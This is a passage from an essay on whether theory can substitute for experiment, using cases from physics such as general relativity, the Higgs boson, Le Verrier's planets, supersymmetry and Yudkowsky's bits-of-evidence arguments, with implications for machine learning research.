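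The collaboration also notes that other compact objects could cast a similar shadow, and that its first limit on how far the shadow's shape can depart from general relativity's prediction is very loose. The image is good evidence that M87 contains something very like a black hole, but it is a much weaker test of general relativity than pulsar timing.

### Numbers the theories had not supplied

On 4 July 2012 the two largest LHC experiments, ATLAS and CMS, each announced a signal of about five standard deviations for a new particle at 125 GeV. Random fluctuations would produce a signal that strong about once in 3.5 million tries. CERN at first called the particle "Higgs-like", because the signal showed that it existed but not that it behaved as the theory requires.

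The Higgs boson's mass filled the largest gap in the theory. If the simplest version of the theory is right, a mass of 125 GeV means that λ, which describes how strongly the Higgs field acts on itself, is about 0.13. Physicists have not yet checked λ directly, because this requires very rare collisions that produce two Higgs bosons at once. They have measured how strongly the boson interacts with the W and Z bosons and with the heaviest matter particles to a precision of roughly 10%, and the results agree with the theory.

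LIGO had to detect a change of about one ten-thousandth of a proton's width in the length of its arms. Its two sites are in Washington State and Louisiana, and a gravitational wave must arrive at them no more than about 10 milliseconds apart, whereas a passing lorry disturbs only one. The collaboration estimated that noise would produce a signal like the first one less than once in 200,000 years. Besides confirming that the waves exist, the detectors showed how often black holes merge and how heavy they are. General relativity does not predict either, because both depend on how many massive stars form in pairs and how they die.

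LIGO found three black hole mergers in its first four months of observing, and by late 2019 it was finding about one candidate a week, according to NSF. The detection rate rises quickly with sensitivity because a detector that is twice as sensitive can detect the same merger twice as far away, and so covers eight times the volume of space. Advanced LIGO was about eight times as sensitive as the original detectors and could search roughly 500 times the volume, which helps to explain why the originals ran for years and found nothing. By 2022 there were about 90 confident detections, including a merger that turned almost five solar masses into gravitational waves (NSF) and the first direct evidence of intermediate-mass black holes, which fall between those left by stars and the supermassive ones at the centers of galaxies.

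The 1919 plates did little more than help astronomers choose between three values for the bending of light. Astronomers got new information from light bending only decades later, when they began to use it to map dark matter and find planets around other stars.

### What the next machines would cost

The LHC stopped in the summer of 2026 for a four-year renovation, according to Digital Journal's *World's largest particle smasher halts for upgrade* (2026). CERN expects the upgraded machine to produce many more collisions and run for at least another decade. In May 2026, CERN's governing council recommended a new electron-positron collider, the FCC-ee, as the LHC's successor, and it aims to decide on it in 2028 (CERN Courier's *Strategy, updated* (2026)). The FCC-ee would mainly measure the Higgs boson and other known particles far more precisely, though CERN also hopes for signs of new physics.

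WinFuture's *Nachfolger des LHC* (2026) puts the cost of the proposed successor to the LHC at about €16 billion. Feresin's *Can CERN’s $19bn effort to rewrite physics survive a fracturing world?* (2026) gives $19 billion, probably the same estimate in another currency, and reports that the funding is not settled. Canelli's *Europe wants to build the biggest particle accelerator on Earth* (2026) also describes the funding as far from guaranteed, and notes that the US Congress cancelled the Superconducting Super Collider in 1993.

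Better measurements of gravitational waves and black holes are cheaper for now. NSF requested $49 million to run LIGO in 2025. It has also spent about $20 million on a further upgrade, and Britain is contributing about £10 million. The upgrade should make LIGO about two and a half times as sensitive as Advanced LIGO was designed to be, which would let it find about 15 times as many mergers. In 2023 India approved a third LIGO detector, which would use American components worth about $80 million. A European grant of €14 million will pay for a new telescope in Namibia that will join the EHT and help make colour films of black holes, according to Radboud University.

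### Whether theorists waited

Theorists mostly didn't wait for these confirmations. Karl Schwarzschild published the first exact solution of Einstein's equations in January 1916, more than three years before the eclipse. His solution later became the standard description of a black hole that doesn't spin. Particle physicists used the theory containing the Higgs boson for about four decades before anyone found the particle. Researchers simulated merging black holes ten years before LIGO recorded a merger.

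Physicists already had evidence for these predictions, however. The discovery of neutral currents and of the W and Z bosons had supported the rest of the Higgs theory, and the shrinking orbit of the Hulse–Taylor pulsar had shown that gravitational waves carry away energy. By the time the most expensive experiments produced results, few experts expected them to contradict the predictions.

General relativity had less experimental support between the world wars, and the lack of good tests slowed research. Eclipse measurements of light bending ranged from about three-quarters to one and a half times the predicted value. Einstein had also proposed testing whether gravity slows clocks, but nobody measured this third effect reliably until 1960, when physicists used gamma rays in a tower at Harvard. In 1922 the mathematician Alfred North Whitehead published a rival theory that matched Einstein's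 on light bending and planetary orbits but predicted that gravity would not slow clocks. Will thinks the inconclusive results partly caused interest in general relativity to decline from the 1920s. Interest returned in the 1960s, when astronomers discovered objects that only general relativity could explain, and new instruments and spacecraft made precise tests possible.

### Expensive experiments encourage theory

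These cases may also make theory look more powerful than it is, because very expensive experiments rarely get built without a prediction. NSF began supporting early studies for LIGO in 1975. In 1984 an advisory committee acknowledged large risks but thought the science justified a substantial investment, according to a statement published by SpaceNews. The committee could hardly have said the same about a detector for waves that no theory predicted. The argument that something new had to appear near 1 TeV gave governments a similar reason to pay for the LHC. When each test takes decades and costs a billion dollars, physicists have a strong reason to calculate first, and nearly all the resulting discoveries will be ones that somebody predicted.

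When experiments are cheap, physicists can make discoveries without a theory to predict them. Anderson found the positron while studying something else, and he didn't need Dirac's prediction because another cloud-chamber photograph cost almost nothing.

Most machine learning experiments are closer in cost to Anderson's photographs than to the LHC. A researcher who can test an idea on a small network in an afternoon has little reason to take a year deriving the answer. Physicists relied on theory most where they could not afford to try things out, so the history of physics doesn't show that theory could replace cheap experiments. Theory-first predictions may be scarce in machine learning because researchers have had less need to look for them, rather than because they are impossible. This could change if the experiments that matter become very expensive.

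## How often has the same way of working failed?

Einstein, Dirac and Higgs are famous partly because their predictions turned out to be right. Many theorists reasoned in much the same way and were wrong, and few people outside physics have heard of them. The famous cases therefore show that theory-first prediction can work, but not how often it does.

In his essay *Einstein's Arrogance*, Yudkowsky defends Einstein's confidence in general relativity before the 1919 eclipse. He argues that Einstein must already have had strong evidence, because nobody picks the right equations out of so many possibilities by chance. The first comment on the essay objects that most theorists who believe they have the right theory are wrong, so Einstein could have been "a lucky draw from the same process". We need to look at the failures to judge that objection.

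### One astronomer and two missing planets

By the 1840s the planet Uranus was drifting away from its calculated positions by about 2 arcseconds a year. One possible explanation, according to *Towards Strong AI* (2024), was that Newton's law failed at great distances from the sun. Urbain Le Verrier in Paris instead assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus, and calculated where it had to be. In September 1846 Johann Galle and Heinrich d'Arrest in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position.

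Le Verrier was much less accurate about the planet's mass and distance. According to *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (Batygin, Adams and colleagues, 2019), he gave it 36 times the Earth's mass and put it 36 times as far from the sun as the Earth, while Neptune has 17 times the Earth's mass and is 30 times as far away. The two errors partly cancelled, because a heavier planet further away can pull on Uranus about as hard as a lighter one nearby. *The contrivance of Neptune* (2016) adds that his planet's elongated orbit ran close to Neptune's real one in the part that most affected Uranus. The discovery was therefore not just luck, but the data determined the planet's direction much better than its mass or orbit.

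In 1859 Le Verrier applied the same reasoning to Mercury. He found an unexplained advance of its perihelion of 38 arcseconds per century, which astronomers later revised to 43, and proposed a planet closer to the sun, Vulcan. In each of Mercury's orbits, a planet of mass m at distance a from the sun would move the perihelion forward by about

ε = (3π/2) × (m/M) × (a/a₁)² / (1 − e²)²

where M is the sun's mass, and a₁ and e are the semi-major axis and eccentricity of Mercury's orbit. A planet with three times the Earth's mass and a three-day orbit gives 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ radians, almost exactly what general relativity gives. Batygin and colleagues note that such planets are very common around other stars, so there was nothing absurd about Vulcan.

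Someone even seemed to have observed Vulcan. A doctor named Lescarbault reported a small body crossing the sun, and Le Verrier inspected his instruments and believed him. But according to *Des premiers travaux de Le Verrier à la découverte de Neptune* (2017), Le Verrier kept searching for Vulcan in vain. Explaining Mercury's orbit required a new law of gravity, the kind of explanation that Le Verrier had been right to pass over for Uranus.

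Batygin and colleagues call Neptune the only successful discovery of this kind within the solar system. They mention fourteen other planets that astronomers proposed between 1848 and 1932, including Vulcan and seven by William Pickering. Nobody has found any of them. Percival Lowell predicted a planet with seven times the Earth's mass from small apparent irregularities in the motion of Uranus. In 1930 Clyde Tombaugh found Pluto near the expected position, but Pluto has only about 1/3,200 of the predicted mass. The irregularities disappeared once astronomers corrected Neptune's mass by 0.5%, so Pluto's position, which had looked like confirmation, was a coincidence.

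### Protons that do not decay

Unlike the planet hunters, who started from anomalies, Howard Georgi and Sheldon Glashow had no anomaly to explain when they proposed in 1974 that the strong, weak and electromagnetic forces are parts of a single force with a symmetry called SU(5). This was the simplest grand unified theory, and it was elegant because the known matter particles of each family fit exactly into one group of ten and one group of five (Dawid and Wells, 2024, *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry*).

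Quarks and electrons share these groups, so the unified force can turn one into the other. A proton, which consists of quarks, can then decay into a positron and a neutral pion. Its lifetime is roughly

τ = M⁴ / (α²mₚ⁵)

in units where the speed of light and ħ are 1. Here mₚ is the proton's mass, α is the strength of the unified force, about 1/40, and M is the mass of the particles that carry it. Theorists estimated M from the energy at which the three forces come closest to having the same strength. If M is 5 × 10¹⁴ GeV, the lifetime is about 3 × 10³⁰ years. Detailed estimates for the simplest theory were mostly around 10³⁰ to 10³¹ years.

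Physicists can test a lifetime that long by watching a great many protons for a few years. The Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan is a huge tank of pure water surrounded by light sensors. *Search for proton decay via p → e+π0 and p → μ+π0* (2020) covers 450,000 tonne-years of observation, or about 1.5 × 10³⁵ proton-years. If the lifetime were 10³¹ years, about 15,000 protons would have decayed during those observations. The experiment put the lifetime for decay into a positron and a neutral pion above 2.4 × 10³⁴ years, more than a thousand times the predicted value.

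This refutes the simplest theory, which earlier detectors had already ruled out in the 1980s, but not unification in general. If every known particle has a heavier partner, the forces meet at about 10¹⁶ GeV instead. The lifetime grows with the fourth power of M, so for this decay it rises above 10³⁵ years, beyond the experimental limit. A theorist quoted in *Where in the World are SUSY and WIMPs?*, a post on Peter Woit's blog, admitted that these partners were "already an excuse for the failure of non-supersymmetric GUTs" (grand unified theories).

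### Superpartners at the LHC

The partners are a prediction of supersymmetry, a proposed symmetry between the particles of matter and the particles that carry forces. If the symmetry were exact, each partner would have the same mass as its known counterpart, and physicists would have found the electron's partner long ago. If the partners exist, they must therefore be heavier, but supersymmetry alone does not determine by how much.

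Many theorists expected superpartners, the particles predicted by supersymmetry, to have masses near that of the Higgs boson. Quantum corrections from very heavy particles should make the Higgs boson far heavier than it is. Hossenfelder (2018), in *Screams for Explanation*, puts these corrections at least 13 orders of magnitude above the measured mass. A theorist can cancel them by adding a suitable constant, but the theory works with the square of the mass, so the constant has to be right to about 26 digits. Superpartners would cancel the corrections automatically if their masses were not much greater than the Higgs boson's. Physicists call a theory natural if it doesn't need such precise adjustments.

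The lightest superpartner could also be the dark matter that holds galaxies together, and the strengths of the three forces meet much more closely with superpartners than without. By the late 1980s these arguments had convinced many particle physicists that a powerful enough collider would find superpartners.

The LHC has found no superpartners. *Supersymmetry searches in CMS Run 2* (2025) excludes gluinos, the partners of the particles that carry the strong force, up to 2.35 TeV, and partners of the top quark up to 1.45 TeV. *Search for squarks and gluinos in pp collisions* (2025), from the ATLAS experiment, includes data from 2022 and 2023 and excludes gluinos up to about 2.25 TeV. These limits assume that superpartners decay in particular ways, and lighter ones could have escaped notice if they decay differently. Greco (2026) says in *Searches for strong production of supersymmetric particles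 with the ATLAS detector* that the rising limits on the classic models are making less standard versions more interesting.

So the experiments have ruled out superpartners at the expected masses, at least in the standard supersymmetric models, but they have not refuted supersymmetry itself. Dawid and Wells note that the measured Higgs mass alone would allow superpartners as heavy as a million GeV, far beyond the reach of the LHC. But superpartners that heavy would not explain why the Higgs boson is light, which was a major reason for expecting them.

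### Einstein after general relativity

Einstein spent most of his last thirty years looking for a theory that would unite gravity and electromagnetism. By then he believed that mathematical simplicity had led him to general relativity, though his surviving notebooks do not support this. He tried adding a fifth dimension, changing the rule for comparing directions at distant points, and giving the metric extra components. None of these theories led to a confirmed prediction, and he dropped several himself because they did not describe matter properly.

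No single experiment refuted Einstein's unified field theory programme, and it did not predict an energy at which new effects should appear. Physicists lost interest because it left out the nuclear forces and did not account for quantum mechanics. Einstein had fewer facts to guide him than in 1915, when he could build on the observation that all bodies fall at the same rate. He had no comparable observation this time, and he gave little weight to the new evidence from atoms and nuclei.

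String theory, the best-known attempt to unify all the forces, has no experimental support so far. Its defenders and critics both cite Einstein's career in support of their positions, as van Dongen (2021) describes in *String theory, Einstein, and the identity of physics*. Kragh (2017), in *Fundamental Theories and Epistemic Shifts*, suggests an older parallel, a nineteenth-century theory that was mathematically attractive but wrong. It held that atoms are vortices in an invisible fluid.

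### Did beauty mislead physicists?

Hossenfelder thinks physicists mistook their taste for evidence. They called the Higgs boson's mass improbable, but nobody knows how probable its possible values are, because we can observe only one universe. A difference of only 10⁻¹⁴ between two constants looks like an extraordinary coincidence if each could have been anything between −1 and 1, but it is what we should expect if all the possible values lie within about 10⁻¹⁴ of one another. Hossenfelder argues that theorists assume the wide range without evidence.

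The usual measure of fine-tuning has a related weakness. It compares the percentage change in a result O with the percentage change in a parameter p that causes it:

Δ = |(p/O) × (dO/dp)|

If O is a − b, with a = 101 and b = 100, then raising a by 1% roughly doubles O, so Δ is about 100. If a theorist instead treats the difference as the basic parameter, Δ is 1, although the world is the same. Profumo (2026), in *What Naturalness Measures*, therefore argues that Δ measures how sensitive a calculation is, not how implausible a theory is.

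Hossenfelder counts one successful prediction from naturalness, the charm quark, and three failures: the Higgs boson's mass, the energy of empty space, and the strong force's unexplained symmetry between matter and antimatter. Physicists often cite two more successes, including the positron, but she points out that physicists recognised these as naturalness problems only after the discoveries. Profumo replies that the charm quark prediction relied on a definite symmetry argument, so its success supports arguments of that kind, but not the habit of calling every finely adjusted number implausible. This seems right and is close to Hossenfelder's own view that theorists do best with well-defined problems.

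Hossenfelder argues that beauty misleads physicists, so she has to explain why Dirac did so well with it. Her answer is that he was really solving a consistency problem, but that is easier to say in hindsight. Supersymmetry also had more than beauty in its favor. It offered a candidate for dark matter, and it required a Higgs boson well below about 180 GeV, twice the mass of the Z boson. Experimenters found the Higgs at 125 GeV.

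The philosopher Richard Dawid also rejects beauty as a reason to trust a theory, because nobody can measure it and no observation connects it with being right. In *The Significance of Non-Empirical Confirmation in Fundamental Physics* (Dawid, 2017), he argues that physicists can still have reason to trust a theory before testing it directly if they have searched hard for an alternative without finding one, if similar theories have passed their tests, or if the theory explains things it was not designed to explain. Each of these is more likely if only a few theories can fit the existing data, which would also give the known theory a better chance of being right. Dawid accepts that this reasoning is never conclusive, since physicists may not have been clever enough to find the alternatives. In *Meta-Empirical Confirmation* (Dawid, 2020), he says his view is a reason to pursue alternatives,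 not to suppress them.

His main example is string theory, but he also points to the Higgs mechanism, which physicists trusted strongly before 2012. But that trust also rested on data, including the discovery of the W and Z bosons. General relativity is an awkward example too, because, as van Dongen points out, Einstein was testing it against Mercury's orbit as he worked, and there were rival theories.

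Dawid also has to explain the disappointment over supersymmetry, which seemed to do well on all three of his criteria. He and James Wells calculated how confident four imaginary physicists should have been in it. The more optimistic ones start by assuming that one in 40 theories that look this promising will succeed. The four physicists' probabilities for supersymmetry range from 22% to 82% before the LHC and from 19% to 61% afterwards. The fall is small because most of the support in the model comes from grand unification, and because the light Higgs boson counts in supersymmetry's favour.

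The figures after the LHC, however, include "split" supersymmetry, in which some superpartners are too heavy to explain the Higgs boson's mass. The probability stays high partly because the hypothesis no longer includes the claim that failed. Dawid and Wells answer that naturalness was never the strongest argument. They hold that physicists should rarely put the chance of an unknown explanation below 1%, so it hardly matters whether a coincidence is one in 10⁴ or one in 10¹⁶. This is a good reason to have been less confident before the LHC, but many physicists had relied on the naturalness argument.

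### What can we conclude without a success rate?

None of these figures is a success rate for theory-first prediction. Hossenfelder's figure of six theory-led breakthroughs out of ten excludes failures by definition, and her count of one success and three failures is informal and covers only one kind of argument. The list of planets mixes careful calculations with careless ones. Dawid and Wells assumed their figure of one in 40 rather than counting cases. To measure a success rate, someone would have to record predictions before the results were known and decide when to give up on those with no deadline, such as supersymmetry.

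Even so, the failures weaken the case for trusting a theorist because of past success. In Maher's thought experiment, 99 correct predictions justified trust in the hundredth. Le Verrier had one spectacular success before he predicted Vulcan, and Einstein had several before his unified theories. Each then applied a method he considered proven to a problem where it did not work, and could not tell in advance that the problem was different.

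A method with a low success rate can still be useful. If one well-argued idea in 40 is right, a researcher who tests all 40 can expect to find one that works, which is far better than trying thousands at random. The other 39 matter more when tests are slow and expensive. Hossenfelder writes in *A Theory with No Strings Attached* (2018), an excerpt from her book, that data used to force physicists to give up mistaken ideals of beauty, but that new experiments now take decades and billions of dollars. In machine learning, testing an elegant but wrong idea takes much less time and money, as long as a small experiment is enough to expose the mistake.

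## Can evidence already in hand be enough to pick out the right theory?

When a journalist asked Einstein what he would do if the 1919 eclipse observations contradicted general relativity, he replied, "Then I would feel sorry for the good Lord. The theory is correct." Yudkowsky defends this answer in *Einstein's Arrogance*. He argues that finding the right theory takes so much evidence that theorists who find it usually have enough to be sure of it. If so, a very able thinker could often do without the confirming experiment.

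### Twenty-seven bits

Yudkowsky counts evidence in bits. Imagine a test that the right hypothesis always passes and that each wrong one has an even chance of passing. That test provides one bit. Two independent tests let through a quarter of the wrong hypotheses, and b bits let through one in 2ᵇ. If there are N wrong hypotheses, each as likely at the start as the right one, the odds in favour of the right one become

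2ᵇ / N

For 100 million hypotheses this gives:

| Evidence | Wrong hypotheses left, on average | Probability of the right one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 98,000 | 0.001% |
| 20 bits | 95 | 1% |
| 27 bits | 0.75 | 57% |
| 34 bits | 0.006 | 99.4% |

A theorist with 20 bits of evidence still has about a hundred candidates and no reason to prefer any of them. At 27 bits the right one is more likely than not, and seven more bits raise its probability above 99%. Yudkowsky thinks it would be a strange coincidence if Einstein's reading had given him enough evidence to notice the right equations but not the few extra bits needed to be confident in them. This applies even if Einstein had only a hunch, because a brain that reliably produces correct hunches must get the information from somewhere.

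The argument fits some discoveries better than others. In a comment on *[SEQ RERUN] Einstein's Arrogance* (MinibearRex, 2011), JoshuaZ tried it on other cases. Kepler could see that ellipses fitted Tycho Brahe's observations as soon as he tried them, and Newton's law of gravity explained Kepler's results and gave a rough account of the tides. In chemistry, however, the theory that burning things release a substance called phlogiston at first had about as much support as the theory that they take something from the air. JoshuaZ thinks a good reasoner in 1680 should arguably have preferred phlogiston, which was wrong. Chemists settled the matter only gradually, by weighing substances and gases before and after burning.

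The economist Robin Hanson, who wrote the comment about a lucky draw, objects to a different part of the argument. Suppose physicists share 20 bits of evidence, and 96 of them each back a different one of the 96 remaining theories. The one who turns out to be right had only a 1% chance, but people remember that physicist and forget the other 95. The last seven bits needed to pick out the right theory came from luck. Another commenter noted that anyone can pick out a theory by flipping coins, which gives no evidence that the theory is right.

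Luck can supply only a few bits, though. It would take about a thousand theorists guessing to make up ten bits, and 100 million to make up all 27. Yudkowsky argues similarly in *Einstein's Speed* that there are too many possible theories for pure chance to find the right one, and that Einstein was right several times in a row, though he admits that history mostly records whoever got there first. So Einstein must have had most of the evidence he needed, but Hanson's objection still applies to the last few bits, which separate a 1% chance from near certainty. Barnes (2022), in *Notes to Prediction versus Accommodation*, cites the philosophers P. D. Magnus and Craig Callender on a version of the same objection, that nobody knows how often proposed theories are true.

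Yudkowsky advises Einstein's critics to wait for an occasion when Einstein was wrong. One came in March 1914, when his letters show him confident in a mistaken theory of gravity. He wrote that he no longer had "the slightest doubt" about it, and he told Besso that he was sure of "the whole system", whether or not the coming eclipse observation succeeded. Editors' notes from the Einstein Papers Project show that the equations in the letter to Besso are a version of the ones he and Grossmann had published in 1913. This was the Entwurf theory, which predicted half the true bending of starlight and which Einstein gave up in 1915. The American Institute of Physics' *Einstein's portrait* quotes the line to Besso as if it concerned the later theory, which astronomers confirmed in 1919.

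Einstein had been more cautious in August 1913, when he told Freundlich in a letter that only an eclipse could decide between his theory and Nordström's: "Nothing can be done here through theoretical means" (quoted in Hentschel 1992, *Einstein's Attitude Towards Experiments*). By March 1914 he had gained no new observations, only the mistaken belief that his equations held for observers moving in any way.

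### Where the list of hypotheses comes from

The figure of 100 million is an illustration. There are infinitely many possible equations for gravity, so a reasoner has to treat some as more likely than others from the start. Yudkowsky thinks Einstein learned how to do this from the laws that physicists already knew. Suppose one in a thousand of the 100 million candidates resembles those laws. Then 17 bits are enough to find the right one among the remaining 100,000, and the other ten bits came from old experiments on other subjects.

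Yudkowsky imagines an Earth where physicists keep Newton's law and add one correction for Mercury, another for clocks at high altitude, and so on, until someone explains all the corrections with general relativity. These physicists would insist that nobody could have found the theory from Mercury's orbit alone, because they would be counting only the evidence about gravity.

But the same shortcut can exclude the right answer. If the new law breaks the pattern, the theorist never examines it, and more evidence only helps them choose among wrong candidates. Einstein's mistaken analogy with the electric field misled him in this way for a while.

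Whether a demand for consistency counts as evidence depends on what the theory has to be consistent with. Agreement with special relativity was indirect evidence, because experiments supported special relativity. Nobody needs an observation to reject a theory that contradicts itself. In the letter to Freundlich, Einstein dismissed a theory by the physicist Max Abraham as mathematically inconsistent. Strictly speaking, such a theory was never a real candidate, but people may take months to find the contradiction, and finding it shortens their list of candidates just as an experiment can. Nordström's theory was consistent, so checking for contradictions could not eliminate it.

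### Three frames of a falling apple

In *That Alien Message*, Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence would think of general relativity by the third frame of a video of a falling apple. Most of the essay is a story about an Earth where the average IQ is 140. Stars begin to flicker in a code that only makes sense from Earth, at one bit per second. After seven weeks, people have about four million bits, which form a picture of a world with different physics. Another picture follows every ten years, and people work out much of that physics from the first few. Yudkowsky accepts that there is a limit to what anyone can learn from a message, since each bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining probability. But four million bits is far more than 27, and he thinks real scientists are nowhere near the limit.

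Even in the story, people have to wait for data. After years of work on the first picture, they still have two leading theories, and they can't eliminate one until the second picture arrives. The third picture forces them to make a major change to their equations.

Yudkowsky compares scientists with an ideal called Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every computer program that could have produced the data. A program of L bits starts with a weight of about 2⁻ᴸ, so each extra bit halves its weight. No real computer could do this, but the rule shows what the video would have to contain. Suppose general relativity takes 100 more bits to write down than Newton's law. It then starts 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely, and can catch up only if it describes the video in 100 fewer bits than Newton's law does. At the speed of a falling apple, the two theories differ by roughly one part in 10¹⁶, which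 no webcam can record. General relativity therefore saves no bits in describing the video and remains 2¹⁰⁰ times less likely.

The computational physicist and blogger titotal doubts that the video would lead even to Newton's law. Under that law all masses attract one another, but two apples falling side by side in a video don't visibly approach each other. The force between two 0.1-kilogram apples half a metre apart is about 2.7 × 10⁻¹² newtons, which moves each apple little more than a nanometre in ten seconds. (titotal's figure for the force is about a tenth of this because of an arithmetic slip, which does not affect the argument.) A gentle breeze pushes an apple several billion times harder. Someone with only the video could more simply suppose that the ground pulls everything down equally, or that the camera is in an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's law, they would have to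 believe in an unseen body about 10²⁵ times as heavy as the apple.

Henry Cavendish measured the attraction between objects in a laboratory, but he used a 160-kilogram ball and a cage to keep out wind and vibration. titotal concludes that a reasoner needs observations that isolate one thing at a time, and that nobody makes such observations by accident. titotal also invites readers to work out physics from pictures of an apple and some grass, then reveals that both are computer graphics made without either theory of gravity.

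The best replies to titotal appeal to simplicity. Physicists find general relativity much harder to calculate with than Newton's law, but its equations fit on one line for someone who already has the mathematics of curved space, and a superintelligence might find that mathematics as natural as we find flat space. This argument is good when the reasoner knows special relativity and the experiments behind it, as Einstein did, but much weaker when the reasoner has only three pictures and no reason to think that anything limits the speed of light.

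Another reply is that the shortest program that reproduces the pictures may not contain the right laws. The basic equations of physics might fit into a kilobyte, and a few pictures contain megabytes, but the program also has to describe the camera, the lighting and the apple, which takes far more space than the laws of motion. A program with a cruder law and a shorter description of everything else could easily be shorter overall. Most of the megabytes describe things like the pattern on the apple's skin, and after 20 frames, as titotal points out, the next one adds very little.

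Yudkowsky claimed only that general relativity would be under consideration. He is right in the sense that an ideal reasoner considers every theory it can write down, but the video of the apple contributes almost nothing. The reasoner could have listed general relativity before seeing the video, and would have no more reason to believe it afterwards.

### Evidence that everyone already had

Mercury's orbit was a far better clue than an apple, but it raises a puzzle for anyone who treats evidence as Yudkowsky does. Clark Glymour described the puzzle in 1980, and Garber, in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, tries to solve it. Bayes' rule gives the probability of a theory T after someone learns evidence e:

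P(T | e) = P(T) × P(e | T) / P(e)

Astronomers already knew about Mercury's extra motion (e) when Einstein finished general relativity (T), so P(e) and P(e | T) were both 1. Bayes' rule then gives P(T | e) = P(T), so Mercury's orbit would not support general relativity at all, a conclusion Glymour calls absurd.

Garber blames the usual theory's hidden assumption that people know every logical consequence of what they believe. Einstein, for example, knew his own equations and the astronomers' figure for Mercury's orbit, but he did not know that the equations gave that figure until he did the calculation in November 1915. Suppose, with invented numbers, that he had given his equations a 50% chance of being right beforehand, and that the right equations had a 90% chance of matching the figure and wrong ones a 5% chance. Finding the match would raise the probability that his equations were right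 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.025), or about 95%. In Yudkowsky's terms, Einstein would have gained about four bits without any new observation.

Garber makes an exception for a theory that someone built to give a known result, because they learn nothing when the theory gives that result. The philosopher Colin Howson rejects Garber's approach and thinks ordinary probability theory can solve the problem. He earlier proposed asking how strongly the evidence would support the theory if nobody knew the evidence yet. Mercury's orbit supports general relativity on either account. Garber's is more useful to Yudkowsky because it explains how a better reasoner could get more evidence out of old data by calculating.

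### Was the eclipse needed?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue on the *If Anyone Builds It* website that the wait for the eclipse did no harm. In doing so, they reject the rule that only new observations count as evidence for a theory. Few philosophers now defend the rule in that form. *State of the field* reports that even those who favour prediction largely agree that a theory gains some support from accommodating known evidence. John Worrall writes that all serious commentators think Mercury's orbit supports general relativity at least as strongly as any new prediction did.

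Worrall thinks a fact's support for a theory depends on whether the theorist needed the fact to build the theory, not on when people learned it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains his reasoning with the wave theory of light. If a physicist uses the light and dark bands from an experiment to calculate the wavelength, those bands give no separate support to the idea that light is a wave. Einstein's formula for Mercury's orbit had no adjustable number, so by this test the orbit does support his theory.

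Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober give another reason to prefer predictions in some cases. Suppose Penny builds a theory from part of the data and correctly predicts the rest, while Annie sees all the data before building hers. Annie may have overfitted, meaning that her theory fits random errors in the data as well as the real pattern. But if we can inspect both theories, we can check for overfitting directly. One way is to take the logarithm of the probability that each theory's best-fitting version gives to the data, then subtract one for each adjustable number in the theory. Once we have both scores, Penny's successful prediction gives us no further reason to prefer her theory.

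Knowing a prediction can also bias the people who test it, a risk that old evidence avoids. Mayo, in *Severe Tests and Novel Evidence*, quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg's remark that a theorist who makes a prediction does not know the result, but the experimenter knows the prediction. In 1919 the astronomers knew Einstein's predicted value when they decided which photographs to trust. Those who measured Mercury's orbit in the nineteenth century could not have favoured his theory, because it did not yet exist.

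Yudkowsky and Soares are therefore right that Mercury's orbit was strong evidence. It even settled the choice that Einstein in 1913 had left to the eclipse, because Nordström's theory gets the orbit wrong. Einstein was right to trust his theory, but they go too far in calling general relativity "clearly correct" before 1919, because the evidence as a whole still gave serious reason for doubt. The astronomer Hugo von Seeliger had attributed Mercury's extra motion to dust near the sun, which could have explained it if there was enough dust. General relativity also implies that the sun's gravity shifts its light slightly towards the red, and Charles St. John looked for this shift in 1917 without finding it. Hentschel describes the evidence on the shift as still mostly negative at the end of 1919, when Einstein told Eddington that the whole theory depended on the shift.

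The eight-year wait that Yudkowsky and Soares mention fits Einstein's 1911 prediction, not his 1915 theory. Bad weather and the war prevented measurements in August 1914 that would have contradicted a theory Einstein had called beyond doubt five months earlier.

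## What do symmetry principles do in physics, and can the symmetries of neural networks do the same?

A theorist can manage with few observations only if there is a good reason to ignore most of the candidate laws, and in physics that reason has often been a symmetry. A symmetry is a change to a system, or to the way we describe it, that leaves a stated quantity or law unchanged. For example, turning an equilateral triangle by 120 degrees leaves its outline unchanged. *Can AI Follow in Einstein's Footsteps?* (Shalyt, Regev et al., 2026) names symmetry, along with simplicity and new mathematics, as a guide that led physicists to many of their deepest theories before anyone tested them. Neural networks also have many symmetries. If these restricted the outcome of training as tightly as symmetry restricts the laws of physics, AI researchers could work out a good deal without experiments.

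### From a symmetry to a conserved quantity

In 1918 the mathematician Emmy Noether proved that, roughly, every continuous symmetry of a physical system has a corresponding quantity that stays constant. A symmetry is continuous if we can make the change as small as we like, as when we slide an object along. Reflecting an object in a mirror is not continuous, because it can't be done partway.

Take two balls joined by a spring on a frictionless track, at positions x₁ and x₂. The energy V stored in the spring depends only on the distance between the balls, so sliding both by the same amount leaves V unchanged. This means that

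∂V/∂x₁ + ∂V/∂x₂ = 0

The force on each ball is minus the slope of V with respect to its position, so the two forces are equal and opposite. Force is the rate at which momentum changes, so the total momentum stays constant. The argument uses no details of the spring, so it works for any force that depends only on distance. Similarly, energy is conserved if the laws do not change with time, and angular momentum is conserved if they are the same in every direction.

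Noether's proof covers systems whose equations of motion follow from a Lagrangian, a single expression that summarises the system. The standard theories of physics have this form, but neural network training generally does not.

### How a symmetry can fix the form of a force

In quantum theory a wave ψ describes an electron, with a complex number at every point in space. Multiplying ψ everywhere by e^(iα), with the same angle α at every point, changes nothing that anyone can measure. Physicists get much more out of this symmetry by demanding that it also hold when α differs from place to place, which makes it a gauge symmetry. The slope of the wave then picks up an extra term:

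∂(e^(iα)ψ) = e^(iα)(∂ψ + i(∂α)ψ)

The electron's equation contains slopes, so the extra term spoils it. The remedy is to introduce a new field A and replace ∂ψ with

∂ψ − iqAψ

If A changes to A + ∂α/q whenever ψ changes, the extra terms cancel. The new field behaves just like the electromagnetic potential, and qAψ describes how it acts on an electron. The photon must also be massless, because a mass term would contain A² and break the symmetry. The Higgs mechanism allows the W and Z bosons to have mass despite this restriction.

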